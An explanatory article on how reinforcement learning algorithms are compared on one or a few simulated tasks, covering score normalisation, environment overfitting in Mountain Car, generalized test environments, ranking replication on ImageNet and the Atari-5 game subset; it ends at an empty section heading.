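# Comparing reinforcement learning algorithms on a single simulated task or a narrow set of tasks

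## What it means to compare learning algorithms on a simulated task

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have proposed many algorithms for this, and theory seldom settles which of them works best on large problems, so researchers usually train the competing algorithms on the same simulated task, or on a few of them, and compare the scores. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and found that 91% of the papers with experiments evaluated algorithms by their performance. Researchers disagree about how far the results of such comparisons apply beyond the tasks tested.

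### How an experiment works

An environment, or task, is the simulated world in which an agent acts. It has a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics that determine how each action changes the state, a reward for each step, and rules for starting and ending an episode. At every step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. The total reward it collects in one episode is its return, and the aim of learning is a policy with a high average return. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Published scores usually leave out the discount, as Castro (2025) points out for Atari games in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. The reported score is therefore often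 not quite the quantity the algorithm was maximising.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a long guide to running such experiments. They placed an agent in a simple maze where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99, so slower routes give a smaller return. They plotted a learning curve of the agent's return against the number of steps it had taken. The curve starts just below 0.2 because the agent stumbled on the goal early. It then stays near zero through a very long second episode, and by the end it varies between 0.84 and 0.86, which means the agent reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps.

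That curve describes one training run, and another run of the same algorithm would look different. Neural networks start from random weights, agents explore partly at random, and the environment may also be random. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and researchers repeat the training with several seeds to see how much the results vary by chance. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), the variation can be so large that when ten runs of one algorithm are split into two groups of five, the groups' average curves look as if they came from different algorithms.

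Hyperparameters are the settings that the designer chooses before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the policy. Patterson and colleagues compare agents and algorithms to the animals in a research study. An agent is like an individual rat in a maze, an algorithm with every hyperparameter fixed is like a subspecies, and an algorithm with its hyperparameters still open is like a species. A researcher who wants to compare two species can easily end up comparing a well-chosen subspecies of one with a badly chosen subspecies of the other. In an example Patterson and colleagues give from Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, the well-known algorithm DQN did worse than a simpler relative when it used hyperparameters tuned for another environment. Its performance improved greatly after they retuned it for Lunar Lander.

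### The algorithm and the policy it produces

Castro defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as a process that receives an environment and produces a policy. Only the policy plays the game or moves the robot and earns a score, so a benchmark measures the algorithm indirectly, through the policies it produces.

An engineer who needs a controller for one particular robot only needs a policy that works. It hardly matters whether the same algorithm would have worked on another machine. But Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) observe in *Can we hop in general?* that a researcher who trains agents on a benchmark such as Atari does not necessarily care about having an agent that plays Atari well. The games stand in for some other problem that is harder to specify. The researcher hopes to reuse the algorithm, which will learn from scratch in the next environment.

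A training run produces a long sequence of policies whose quality goes up and down, so scoring an algorithm requires a rule for which policy counts as the result. Researchers either choose this rule or accept a software library's default. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, found three rules in common libraries: keep the last policy, keep the one that did best on recent training episodes, or keep the one that did best in separate test episodes. They trained PPO, a standard algorithm, with 30 seeds on each of seven control tasks and estimated the return of every policy along the way from 500 starting states. The usual rules often picked a policy considerably worse than the best one in the run. Because a score depends on this rule as well as on the algorithm, hyperparameters, environment, seeds and length of training, two papers can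 report different scores for the same algorithm without either having made a mistake.

### Suites and combined scores

Most papers use more than one task, and a published set of environments that researchers use together is called a suite. The Arcade Learning Environment offers around 60 Atari games. For continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the torque on a joint, two common choices are the tasks in OpenAI Gym (Gym) and the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC). Both simulate simplified robots with the MuJoCo physics engine. Suites differ considerably in size. *Building2Building* (2026) lists 16 families of tasks for the video-game suite Procgen, 50 tasks for the robotics suite Meta-World, and 100 for RLBench, another robotics suite.

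Returns from different tasks have different scales, so researchers normalise them before combining them. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe the usual method for Atari:

normalised score = (agent's return − random play's return) / (human's return − random play's return)

Random play then scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1 in every game. The last step is to combine the normalised scores into one number, which can be done in several ways. Suppose an algorithm runs once on each of eight tasks and scores 0, 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 51.

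- The mean is 7.0, although seven of the eight scores are 1.6 or lower. Outliers of this size do occur: Agarwal and colleagues note two algorithms that score above 50 on the game James Bond.
- The median, the midpoint of the ordered list, is 0.9. It ignores the outlier, but it ignores much else too. If the 0.4 fell to 0, the median would stay at 0.9.
- The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Here it is 0.85, and it would fall to 0.75 if the 0.4 became 0.

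Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM as a compromise because it resists outliers but still responds to most of the scores. They also found that the ranking of algorithms on Atari can depend on which summary is used. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that weighting tasks equally is not neutral if a suite contains several slight variants of one task, because that task then counts several times.

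### Model-free and model-based methods

A model-free method learns how to act without learning to predict the environment. Some adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to high returns more likely. Others learn the return the agent can expect after taking each action in each state, called the action's value, and choose the action with the highest value. Actor-critic methods learn both a policy and values, and use the values to steady the changes to the policy. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), they are among the model-free approaches best suited to control problems and need very little prior knowledge. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a popular example.

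A model-based method learns to predict what happens next, given a state and an action. It can use these predictions to plan, by comparing the likely results of several courses of action before taking one, or as extra training data. A Dyna-style method, for example, trains its policy partly on transitions that the learned model generates, so it learns more from each real step. The main advantage is sample efficiency, which is how well an algorithm performs for a given amount of interaction with the environment. This matters most where interaction is slow or expensive. The risk is that the model may be wrong, so that the policy learns from events that would never happen.

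Comparing model-based and model-free agents fairly takes care even on one task, because the result can depend on whether performance is plotted against episodes or steps. Patterson and colleagues imagine a model-based agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring a maze in its first episode, and a model-free agent that finds the goal in 100. The model-based agent may act almost perfectly by its second episode, so it would appear to learn much faster in a plot against episodes, though a plot against steps might show little difference.

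### Three claims from one experiment

Suppose that algorithm A gets a higher average return than algorithm B on some task. A reader may take this result to support any of three claims:

- **The local claim:** A beat B here.
- **The class claim:** A will beat B on tasks of this kind.
- **The general claim:** A is the better algorithm.

For any environment E, let D(E) be algorithm A's expected normalised score in E minus algorithm B's, with hyperparameters and training length held fixed. The local claim is that D is above zero in the one environment used in the experiment. The experiment tests this claim directly, and if it uses enough seeds to rule out luck, no other data are needed.

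The class claim is about D in environments where nobody has run the algorithms. Measurements in one environment don't limit what D can be in another, so the claim also needs the premise that the other tasks resemble this one in whatever respects made A win. Patterson and colleagues find the class claim implicit in published rankings, since a ranking is in effect a recommendation to use the winner in similar environments. But it is unclear which environments count as similar. Voelcker and colleagues argue that researchers group tasks by intuitive labels such as "legged robot" or "visual observations", and that few have tested whether algorithms behave alike on tasks that share a label.

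To make the general claim, one has to say which environments count and how much. This weighted range of environments is the target distribution, and the claim is that the weighted average of D over it is above zero. Patterson and colleagues doubt that anyone can usually show this. The space of problems where an algorithm might be used is "large and wholly unspecified", and even if someone defined it, covering it would probably require too many experiments. Designers may also, intentionally or not, fit an algorithm to its test environment at the expense of the target distribution, which is known as environment overfitting.

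Jordan and colleagues (2020) add that "better" should include ease of use. Their general question is which algorithms perform well across a wide variety of environments with little or no tuning for each. To show why this matters, they give the extreme case of an algorithm that treats every parameter of its policy as a hyperparameter. Someone who tuned it long enough would find an excellent policy and report an excellent score, even though the algorithm itself had learned nothing.

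### An invented example with three tasks

The following numbers are made up. Assume so many runs that chance plays no part, and assume that both algorithms have had equal tuning.

| Task | Random play | Expert | A's return | B's return | A, normalised | B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 0 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,100 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Balancing a pole | 20 | 500 | 404 | 428 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
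| Maze | 0 | 100 | 30 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A paper that reports only the hopping robot would show that A is better by a comfortable margin. One that reports only the maze would show B scoring twice as high as A, and one that reports only pole balancing would show B slightly ahead. Each paper would be right about its own task, but a reader could not tell from its data that the other tasks come out differently.

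Even when all three tasks are reported, the ranking of A and B depends on how their scores are combined. B has the higher mean normalised score (0.72 to A's 0.67), but A has the higher median (0.80 to 0.70). Averaging the raw returns also favours A, but only because returns on the hopping task are in the thousands and dominate the average. The tasks can also be weighted by their share of the problems that matter. If hopping makes up 60% of those problems and the other two tasks 20% each, A's weighted mean is 0.76 and B's is 0.71. If the other two tasks always split the remainder equally, A overtakes B when hopping's share reaches about 47%. That share depends on what someone wants the algorithm for and can't be read from the table.

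### Two views of single-task results

Results might be much more consistent across real tasks than across these invented ones. If A's advantage came from something that helps on nearly every task, the three rows would agree, and any one of them would be enough to compare the algorithms. Researchers hold two broad views on the empirical question of whether results usually agree across real tasks.

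Relative scores on a single task may be informative even when the scores themselves are not. A return of 2,700 on a hopping robot means nothing in a maze, but if algorithm A beat algorithm B on the robot, that may still be a reason to expect A to win again. The idea has support elsewhere in machine learning. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that absolute performance often changes when the test data changes slightly, while rankings transfer surprisingly well across classical benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes an example from image recognition. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, intending it to differ from the standard ImageNet dataset in everything but size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the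 designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. However, those models learned from fixed datasets, whereas a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data as it acts.

The opposing view is that rankings do not carry over from one environment to another reliably enough to be useful, so the winner reflects the task as much as the algorithm. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, call the results of such comparisons "critically sensitive" to the design of the environment, its rewards and its randomness. Patterson and colleagues liken a ranking from a few environments to a generalisation from a small and biased sample.

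The two views lead to different predictions about what happens when algorithms are ranked on one task, then trained afresh and ranked on a second task that looks much like the first. The order should mostly stay the same if relative scores carry over, but reversals should be common if they do not, even between tasks that a person would describe in the same words.

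## Mountain Car: how an algorithm can be fitted to its test

A ranking may not hold on other tasks because the designer fitted one of the algorithms to the test task. The problem is easy to see in Mountain Car, a small task with a well-known solution.

### The task

A car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The agent observes the car's position x and velocity v, and at each step it can push right, push left or do nothing. It receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, so its return is minus the number of steps it took. The standard equations, as they appear in *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026), are:

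new v = v + 0.001a − 0.0025 cos(3x)

new x = x + new v

Here a is 1 for a push to the right, −1 for a push to the left and 0 for no push. The position runs from −1.2 to the goal at 0.5, and the velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. The term with 0.001 represents the engine, and the term with 0.0025 represents gravity. Gravity is stronger than the engine between about x = −0.39 and x = 0.39, so a car that starts at rest in the valley and only pushes right will stall.

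Patterson and colleagues trace the task to Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis, where it involved a puck on a hill. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later developed its present form, which remained standard for over 20 years. Gym then limited episodes to 200 steps to help neural networks learn the task.

A simple rule, always pushing in the direction the car is already moving, solves the task. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, measured an average return of −119.5 for this rule. *Chebyshev Policies and the Mountain Car Problem* presented an analytical solution for the exact optimum only in 2026, 36 years after Moore's thesis. The optimal control is quite simple, but modern learning agents still fall well short of it.

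### An algorithm that already knows the answer

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, describe an extreme case in which a designer submits an "algorithm" for Mountain Car that follows the optimal policy from the first step. It learns nothing, but it beats every competitor that has to learn. The comparison is unfair because a test in a single environment doesn't control for what the designer already knew about that environment. Designers can also build in knowledge less blatantly, for instance through how the agent represents states, its initial value estimates, or its learning rate.

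OpenAI Gym's *Leaderboard*, a page that anyone can edit, includes an example close to the extreme case. For Mountain Car, it lists how many episodes each entry needed before it could average −110 over 100 consecutive episodes. The first entry needed 0 because it uses a preset formula, while the entries that learned needed between 10 and 1,967. The preset entry is openly labelled, but a reader who looked only at the numbers would take it for the best learner.

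Kundu had a language model act as the designer, giving Claude Opus 5.5 the source code of Mountain Car and asking it to write all the weights of a policy network without training or trial runs. The best of its three networks averaged −103.7 and the middle one −110.1. The standard algorithm PPO trained for 5 million steps but never reached the goal, so it scored −200, the lowest score Gym's time limit allows. Claude had mostly rewritten the known rule as a network, and its best network chose the same action as the rule in 95% of the states it visited. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, Claude had no equally good formula to draw on, and PPO did better. Claude's best network averaged −172.8, while PPO reached −90.8 after only 100,000 steps.

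### Overfitting the data and overfitting the environment

Whiteson and colleagues model a test as an interaction between a designer, who builds an agent, and an evaluator, who scores it. They assume the designer wants the highest possible score even if the agent is useless elsewhere. They don't think real researchers behave like this, and they say bias is usually unintentional. But if even a self-interested designer cannot exploit a test, honest designers don't need to worry about their own biases.

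They then distinguish two ways in which a good test score can mislead:

- **Data overfitting** is a fault in what the algorithm produces, such as a policy or an image classifier. The product fits the particular data it came from and does badly on new data from the same environment.
- **Environment overfitting** is a fault in the learning algorithm itself, which learns badly in other environments for which its designer intended it.

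Whiteson and colleagues consider environment overfitting a bigger problem in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. In supervised learning, the designer has limited data and can't be certain what distribution it came from, so the safest course is to submit an algorithm that would work for any distribution that could have produced the data. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually has a copy of the simulator that the evaluator will use. They can try any number of state representations and learning rates in it, learning more about the test with each attempt, and may have little uncertainty left by the time the test takes place. Fresh episodes protect against data overfitting but not against environment overfitting, because they come from the same environment.

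Later work suggests that the 2011 paper underestimated data overfitting, which it describes as typically not a concern in reinforcement learning. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents with optimal rewards in training could perform drastically differently when tested. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a game that generates new levels. They trained agents on some levels, tested them on others, and found a surprising amount of overfitting. The disagreement is partly about whether a new level counts as new data or as a new environment. Either way, these experiments test a trained policy on something new, whereas environment overfitting concerns how well an algorithm learns from scratch in other environments, so an algorithm could do well at one and badly at the other.

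### Fitting and overfitting

Designing an algorithm for a narrow purpose can be reasonable. Whiteson and colleagues define "fitting" as customising an algorithm to perform well on its target distribution even if it does worse in environments outside it, and they consider this always desirable. Overfitting improves the algorithm's test results while worsening its performance on the target distribution, so it is always undesirable.

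The same design choice can be fitting or overfitting, depending on the algorithm's purpose. Suppose an algorithm relies on the car's velocity never exceeding 0.07. This is fitting if the designer only wants to control cars with that limit, but overfitting if the algorithm is meant for vehicles in general. The code and the score aren't enough to tell which it is, so someone has to state first what the algorithm is meant to control.

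If an engineer's target is a single system, the test and the target are the same, so there is nothing to overfit. But Whiteson and colleagues point out that such an engineer may not need a learning algorithm at all. Agents learn to reduce their uncertainty about the environment. If the engineer knows the environment completely, there is no such uncertainty, and a planning method such as dynamic programming can compute a good policy directly from the known dynamics. This holds even if the environment is random. Someone who knows that a die is fair will not predict the next throw any better after watching a thousand throws.

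This argument seems right for Mountain Car, which has only two state variables and published equations. It is weaker in two other situations. The first is when the environment is not fully known. An engineer with one physical robot rarely knows its friction and wear exactly, so for all the engineer knows, it could be any of many slightly different environments, and learning helps to find out which. The second is when the environment is fully known but too large for exact planning. The rules of Go contain no uncertainty, but programmers train Go agents by self-play because nobody can compute the best move in every position. In both situations an engineer can reasonably compare learning algorithms on the one system that matters, and needs only the local claim.

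### The good-faith defence of single-task tests

Whiteson and colleagues accept that tests in a single environment "can still produce meaningful results" if designers make a good-faith effort not to overfit. They give the example of Mountain Car, where researchers kept publishing experiments that showed real learning even though they already knew how to solve the task. Those results are meaningful as long as the researchers ignored what they knew when they built their agents. Whiteson and colleagues also mention Sutton's 1996 paper, which tested tile coding, a way of representing states, on particular small environments, though no reader would infer that the method is useful only there.

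If a designer settles the algorithm and all its hyperparameters before trying the task, the task cannot have influenced the design, so the score is a fair sample of how the algorithm performs on new tasks. Patterson and colleagues also recommend familiar tasks as sanity checks because researchers know what good performance looks like on them, which they don't for new tasks. On Mountain Car, an older algorithm called Sarsa(λ), combined with tile coding, finds a good policy in about a dozen episodes. DQN learns much more slowly, is less stable and settles on a worse policy, which suggests that it has room for improvement.

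Even a fair test on Mountain Car covers only one environment. Tile coding divides the possible states into cells, and a full grid needs exponentially more cells as the number of state variables grows. Its success with Mountain Car's two variables is weak evidence about how it would compare with DQN on an Atari screen with thousands of pixels. Patterson and colleagues themselves doubt that small simulated tasks are as useful for ranking algorithms as for finding faults in them.

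In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) noted that reinforcement learning had no hidden test set of the kind used in supervised learning, and that running everyone's code on unseen environments would be expensive. They instead asked users to publish their source code with a write-up of the method and its parameters, so that others could judge whether an algorithm had "overfit" the task.

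Whiteson and colleagues do not rely on good faith because well-intentioned researchers can build in prior knowledge without noticing. If a new algorithm scores higher, nobody can be sure whether it learns better or its designer knew more about the task. Published code only partly solves this because it shows the final design, but usually not how many earlier versions the designer tried on the same task and abandoned.

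Patterson and colleagues describe two other ways overfitting can happen without dishonesty. First, researchers may adjust an environment to suit an algorithm. For example, if DQN does badly at swinging up a pendulum, they might add a time limit and random starting positions to make learning feasible, and the new version may then favour DQN over other methods. Second, publication standards can lead researchers to pursue ever smaller gains on the same benchmarks, because the community expects every new algorithm to show clear improvements on them. The good-faith defence is therefore strongest for an untuned algorithm on a task its designer has never studied, and much weaker for a task like Mountain Car, which the whole field has studied for decades.

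### Generalized environments

As a remedy, Whiteson and colleagues propose testing agents in environments that the designer cannot identify in advance. The same four researchers had already recommended "parameterized problem generators" in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*. In Mountain Car, for instance, such a generator could vary the strength of gravity from one trial to the next.

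The 2011 paper defines a generalized environment as G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ is a probability distribution over them. Choosing G means specifying the target distribution. In the Reinforcement Learning Competitions, for example, agents had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering. The wind velocity differed between trials and was unknown to the agent, which had to adapt during each trial.

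In the open version of the method, everyone knows G, and the test proceeds as follows:

1. The designer draws as many environments from G as they like and tunes the agent on them without limit.
2. The designer submits the finished agent.
3. For each test trial, the evaluator draws a new environment from G, and the agent learns in it.
4. The evaluator combines the scores from all the trials.

This guards against data overfitting because the test generates fresh data, and against environment overfitting because an agent built around one environment will do badly in most of the others. The designer can still customise the agent to G as a whole, which is legitimate if G is the real target. But G may be only an approximation. For example, someone building a helicopter controller may have limited information about typical winds, so the agent may do well in the assumed winds and badly in real ones.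 Whiteson and colleagues call this uncertainty overfitting.

The secret version also guards against uncertainty overfitting. The designer receives a fixed set of tuning environments but never sees G, and the evaluator tests the agent on different environments from the same source. Nobody has to define G mathematically, as long as someone can supply sample environments. However, a trusted third party has to run the test and keep G hidden, which is feasible for a competition but probably not for comparing algorithms published years apart.

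A meta-generalized version would offer the same protection even if the designer knew the whole arrangement. It uses a distribution over generalized environments, which represents the evaluator's uncertainty about the target. In the helicopter example, one generalized environment might describe a calm region and another a stormy one. The evaluator repeatedly draws a generalized environment and runs the agent through a series of environments from it. Within each series, the agent can learn what kind of region it is in. The number of trials could be prohibitive.

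All three versions need a way to combine scores, and a plain average depends on each environment's scale of rewards, which is often arbitrary. Whiteson and colleagues suggest the sign test instead. The evaluator runs both algorithms in the same sampled environments and counts how often each one wins. This avoids the scale problem but ignores how large each win was.

### The tile-coding experiment

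Whiteson and colleagues ran an experiment with Sarsa(λ) to show that their method could reveal something a single-task test would miss. This algorithm estimates the value of each action in each state and adjusts its estimates as it acts. The parameter λ controls how far back each adjustment extends to earlier steps. Because position and velocity vary continuously, the algorithm needs a way to treat similar states alike. Tile coding does this by laying several overlapping grids over the range of possible states and estimating a state's value from the weights of the tiles that contain it.

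With simple tile coding, the designer must know the range in advance. If the grids cover far too wide a range, most tiles go unused and the rest are too coarse. Whiteson and colleagues therefore wrote a range-adaptive variant that spreads its tiles over the values observed so far. When a new value is outside that range, the variant stretches the grids and transfers the old weights to the new tiles, averaging them where several old tiles fall within one new tile.

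They compared three families of agents:

- **A, adaptive:** no information about the range, which it works out as it goes.
- **B, baseline:** a fixed range just wide enough to cover every environment in the experiment.
- **C, "cheater":** a fixed range that is exactly right for each environment.

They made a generalized environment from each of three classic tasks: Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World. The sampled environments differed in how much noise affected the outcomes of actions and whether episodes began from a fixed or random state. The researchers also scaled, shifted, inverted or otherwise transformed the observations, so the range of values varied widely between environments.

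Each family had 3,024 configurations (7 learning rates, 9 values of λ, 4 numbers of grids, 4 grid resolutions and 3 tile layouts). Whiteson and colleagues ran every configuration for 70,000 steps in each of 25 tuning environments, or 75,600 runs per family for each task. They picked the configuration with the highest average reward per completed episode and ran it once in each of 100 new environments.

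A did significantly better than B in all three generalized environments (p < 0.05), and it roughly matched C despite having no information about the range. In the sign test, A was also more likely than not to beat B in all three environments, and there was no clear difference between A and C.

On ordinary Mountain Car, this advantage would probably have disappeared. The designer could look up the range of positions and velocities, or find it by running the simulator, and give it to the baseline. B would then be the same as C, and adapting to the range would bring no benefit. Whiteson and colleagues expect that, for many other forms of adaptability too, simpler methods that overfit the task will do as well or better in a single-task test.

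They also pooled the three generalized environments into one, and the method of combining scores affected which configuration of A looked best. The configuration with the highest average score was significantly worse in head-to-head trials than one chosen by Copeland's method, a voting rule that favours the candidate with the best record in pairwise contests.

Whiteson and colleagues say that their setup was artificial and designed to favour the adaptive approach. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking can depend on whether the test environment varies, but not how often this happens with algorithms people actually use. Later experiments with traffic signals measured such changes in ranking directly.

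### Choosing the distribution

Someone still has to decide which environments a generalized environment includes. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a version of Mountain Car that varies the force of the engine and the mass of the car. It has fixed, random and extreme forms. The researchers chose the ranges of force and mass by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed form would struggle on the random form and fail on the extreme one. Other ranges would have made the test easier or harder, and might have favoured a different algorithm.

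*Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer, 2026) cites the 2009 work of Whiteson and colleagues when it warns that results from a few environments may not generalise. It offers a generator that can produce an unlimited number of continuous-control tasks, each with a known optimal policy. Building one task's optimal policy into an algorithm would not help a designer much, because the next task has a different one. But the reward in these tasks depends on how closely the agent's actions match those of a randomly generated neural network, and it is unclear which practical problems the tasks resemble.

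## Atari: how well one game predicts the results on 57

Researchers have published scores for dozens of algorithms on largely the same 57 Atari games, so these scores can be used to measure how often a ranking from one task is misleading. If relative scores carry over from one game to others, the ranking on one game should be close to the ranking on all 57. For some games it is, but mainly because the algorithms differ so much in strength.

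### Why the difficulty of a task might cancel out

An agent's return depends partly on factors other than its algorithm, such as how hard the task is and how long the agent trained. When two algorithms train on the same task for the same number of steps, these factors affect both, so a hard task may lower both returns without changing which algorithm scores higher.

A simple model makes the argument more exact. Suppose that algorithm A's expected normalised score in environment E is the sum of three terms:

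score(A, E) = q(A) + h(E) + r(A, E)

Here q(A) is A's general strength, h(E) is how easy the environment is for every algorithm, and r(A, E) is how well A suits this environment in particular. The difference between A and B is then:

D(E) = [q(A) − q(B)] + [r(A, E) − r(B, E)]

The term h(E) has dropped out. For example, A and B might score 0.9 and 0.7 in an easy environment and 0.4 and 0.2 in a hard one, and A would lead by 0.2 in both. A stronger algorithm stays ahead as long as its advantage in general strength is larger than any disadvantage in suitability. So the argument works if algorithms differ more in general strength than in how well they suit particular tasks. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer can differ for each pair of algorithms.

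Even when two algorithms train for the same number of steps, that number can determine which one scores higher, as when A learns quickly but levels off early and B learns slowly but ends up higher. A task's difficulty can also hide a difference between them, if the task is so easy that both reach the maximum score or so hard that neither scores anything.

### The precedent from image recognition

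ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For most of the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers by their accuracy on the same published test images, and many suspected that years of tuning had fitted the models to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They followed the original procedure closely, taking photographs of a similar age from Flickr and paying crowd workers to check the labels.

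Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. But a simple formula predicted the new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the old test would score about 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scored 70% would score about 57.5%. The gap between them grows slightly, from 10 points to 11.1. The later models lost the least accuracy. If tuning to the old images had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their designers could learn from everyone's earlier attempts. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just a little harder.

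The order of the models hardly changed. ResNet-152 was 21st on both tests, and AlexNet, from 2012, was 64th on both. The leading model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but these two had been only 0.4 points apart on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one, where the margin of error was about one point.

This experiment tested finished models on new images, but comparing learning algorithms also requires training new models. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) did this in *ImageNot*, using the dataset mentioned earlier. Like ImageNet, it has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each, but the two share no categories. They chose the images from a huge web collection by comparing captions with dictionary definitions of the categories, and nobody checked the labels.

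Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known designs from scratch on this data. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. Their gains relative to AlexNet also matched closely. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided each design's accuracy by AlexNet's on the same dataset, the ratios for the two datasets fell almost on a straight line with a slope of 1.01.

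Noisy labels can lower classifiers' scores without changing their order. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect classifier would score about 80%, and one that classifies about 80% of the images correctly would score about 64%.

Salaudeen and Hardt knew which order to expect, so they might have unconsciously kept tuning a design until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they fixed the tuning budget in advance and made it the same for every design. Their choice of designs probably helped the result, though, because they picked milestones from a decade of progress, and large gaps are easier to reproduce than small ones. When they trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. They also cite Kornblith and colleagues, who found that rankings did not replicate cleanly on some older and smaller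 datasets. Similarly, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) corrected the ImageNet labels and reported that gains on the old labels closely matched gains on the new ones for weaker models, but less closely for the recent, stronger ones.

Moritz Hardt, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that rankings rather than scores are the "primary scientific export" of machine learning benchmarks. He doesn't claim to know fully why rankings replicate, and he thinks the field got by "mostly by sheer luck". He also describes conditions under which rankings stop replicating, such as unequal preparation. Language models learn from different collections of web text, so a worse model may score higher because it saw more material like the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* deals with this by giving every model the same extra training for the task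 before testing it. In reinforcement learning, the obvious counterpart is unequal tuning of hyperparameters.

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo calls the 2019 result "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". The ranking stayed the same under one change, to new and harder images of the same kind. Reinforcement learning needs separate evidence, preferably from algorithms that learned each task from scratch.

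### Predicting 57 games from a few

*Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) estimated that a single run of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on all 57 Atari games takes 13,680 hours of GPU time and costs about $36,000 at standard cloud prices. Many researchers therefore used only a handful of games, and different papers used different ones. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the handful that best predicts an algorithm's median score over all 57.

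They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected published scores for 116 algorithms and kept the 62 that had results on at least 40 games.
2. They normalised the scores in the usual way, but with the human reference player at 100 instead of 1. Because scores still differed by orders of magnitude, they replaced each score x with log₁₀(1 + x), counting negative scores as zero.
3. For a given subset of games, they used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted the median from the scores on those games.
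4. They repeated this for every possible set of five eligible games, which comes to about 3.8 million sets. They kept the set with the lowest error in cross-validation, a procedure that repeatedly fits the weights on nine tenths of the algorithms and tests them on the rest.

The winning set, Atari-5, consists of Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. The researchers then picked the best three of these games and the best one of those three, so that anyone who started with a small set could extend it later. They also added five games to make a set of ten. For comparison, they fitted weights to the seven games in the first DQN paper, which were Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

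| Games | R² | Approximate relative error |
|---|---|---|
| One (Name This Game) | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| Three (plus Battle Zone and Phoenix) | 0.976 | 13.7% |
| Five (Atari-5) | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Ten | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| Seven from the first DQN paper | 0.756 | 38.9% |

R² is the share of the variation in the log medians that the prediction accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

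These figures strongly support the case for relative scores. A single well-chosen game accounts for 86% of the variation among dozens of algorithms on the whole suite, and predicts the results better than the seven games that DQN's designers used. An algorithm's normalised score on Name This Game is already a fair estimate of its median score across the suite, so it hardly needs a formula. The result also doesn't depend on the particular games in Atari-5. Another set of five with no games in common (Assault, Bank Heist, Ms. Pac-Man, Video Pinball and Yars' Revenge) reached an R² of 0.972.

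Atari-5 gives its five games very different weights: 0.382 for Battle Zone, 0.311 for Name This Game, 0.124 for Phoenix, 0.081 for Q*bert and 0.068 for Double Dunk. An algorithm that scores 100 on all five gets a predicted median of about 85. Doubling its Battle Zone score would raise the prediction to about 111, while doubling its Double Dunk score would raise it only to about 89. The ranking of two similar algorithms therefore depends largely on their scores on Battle Zone and Name This Game.

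The method also did reasonably well on Go-Explore, an algorithm that was not in the data. Go-Explore's designers used a much longer time limit for each game, which changes the best way to play. In Demon Attack, for example, a short limit rewards taking risks to score quickly, while a long one rewards staying alive. Atari-5 nevertheless predicted a median of 1,620 when the true figure was 1,446, an error of 12%.

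### Games that predict well and games that don't

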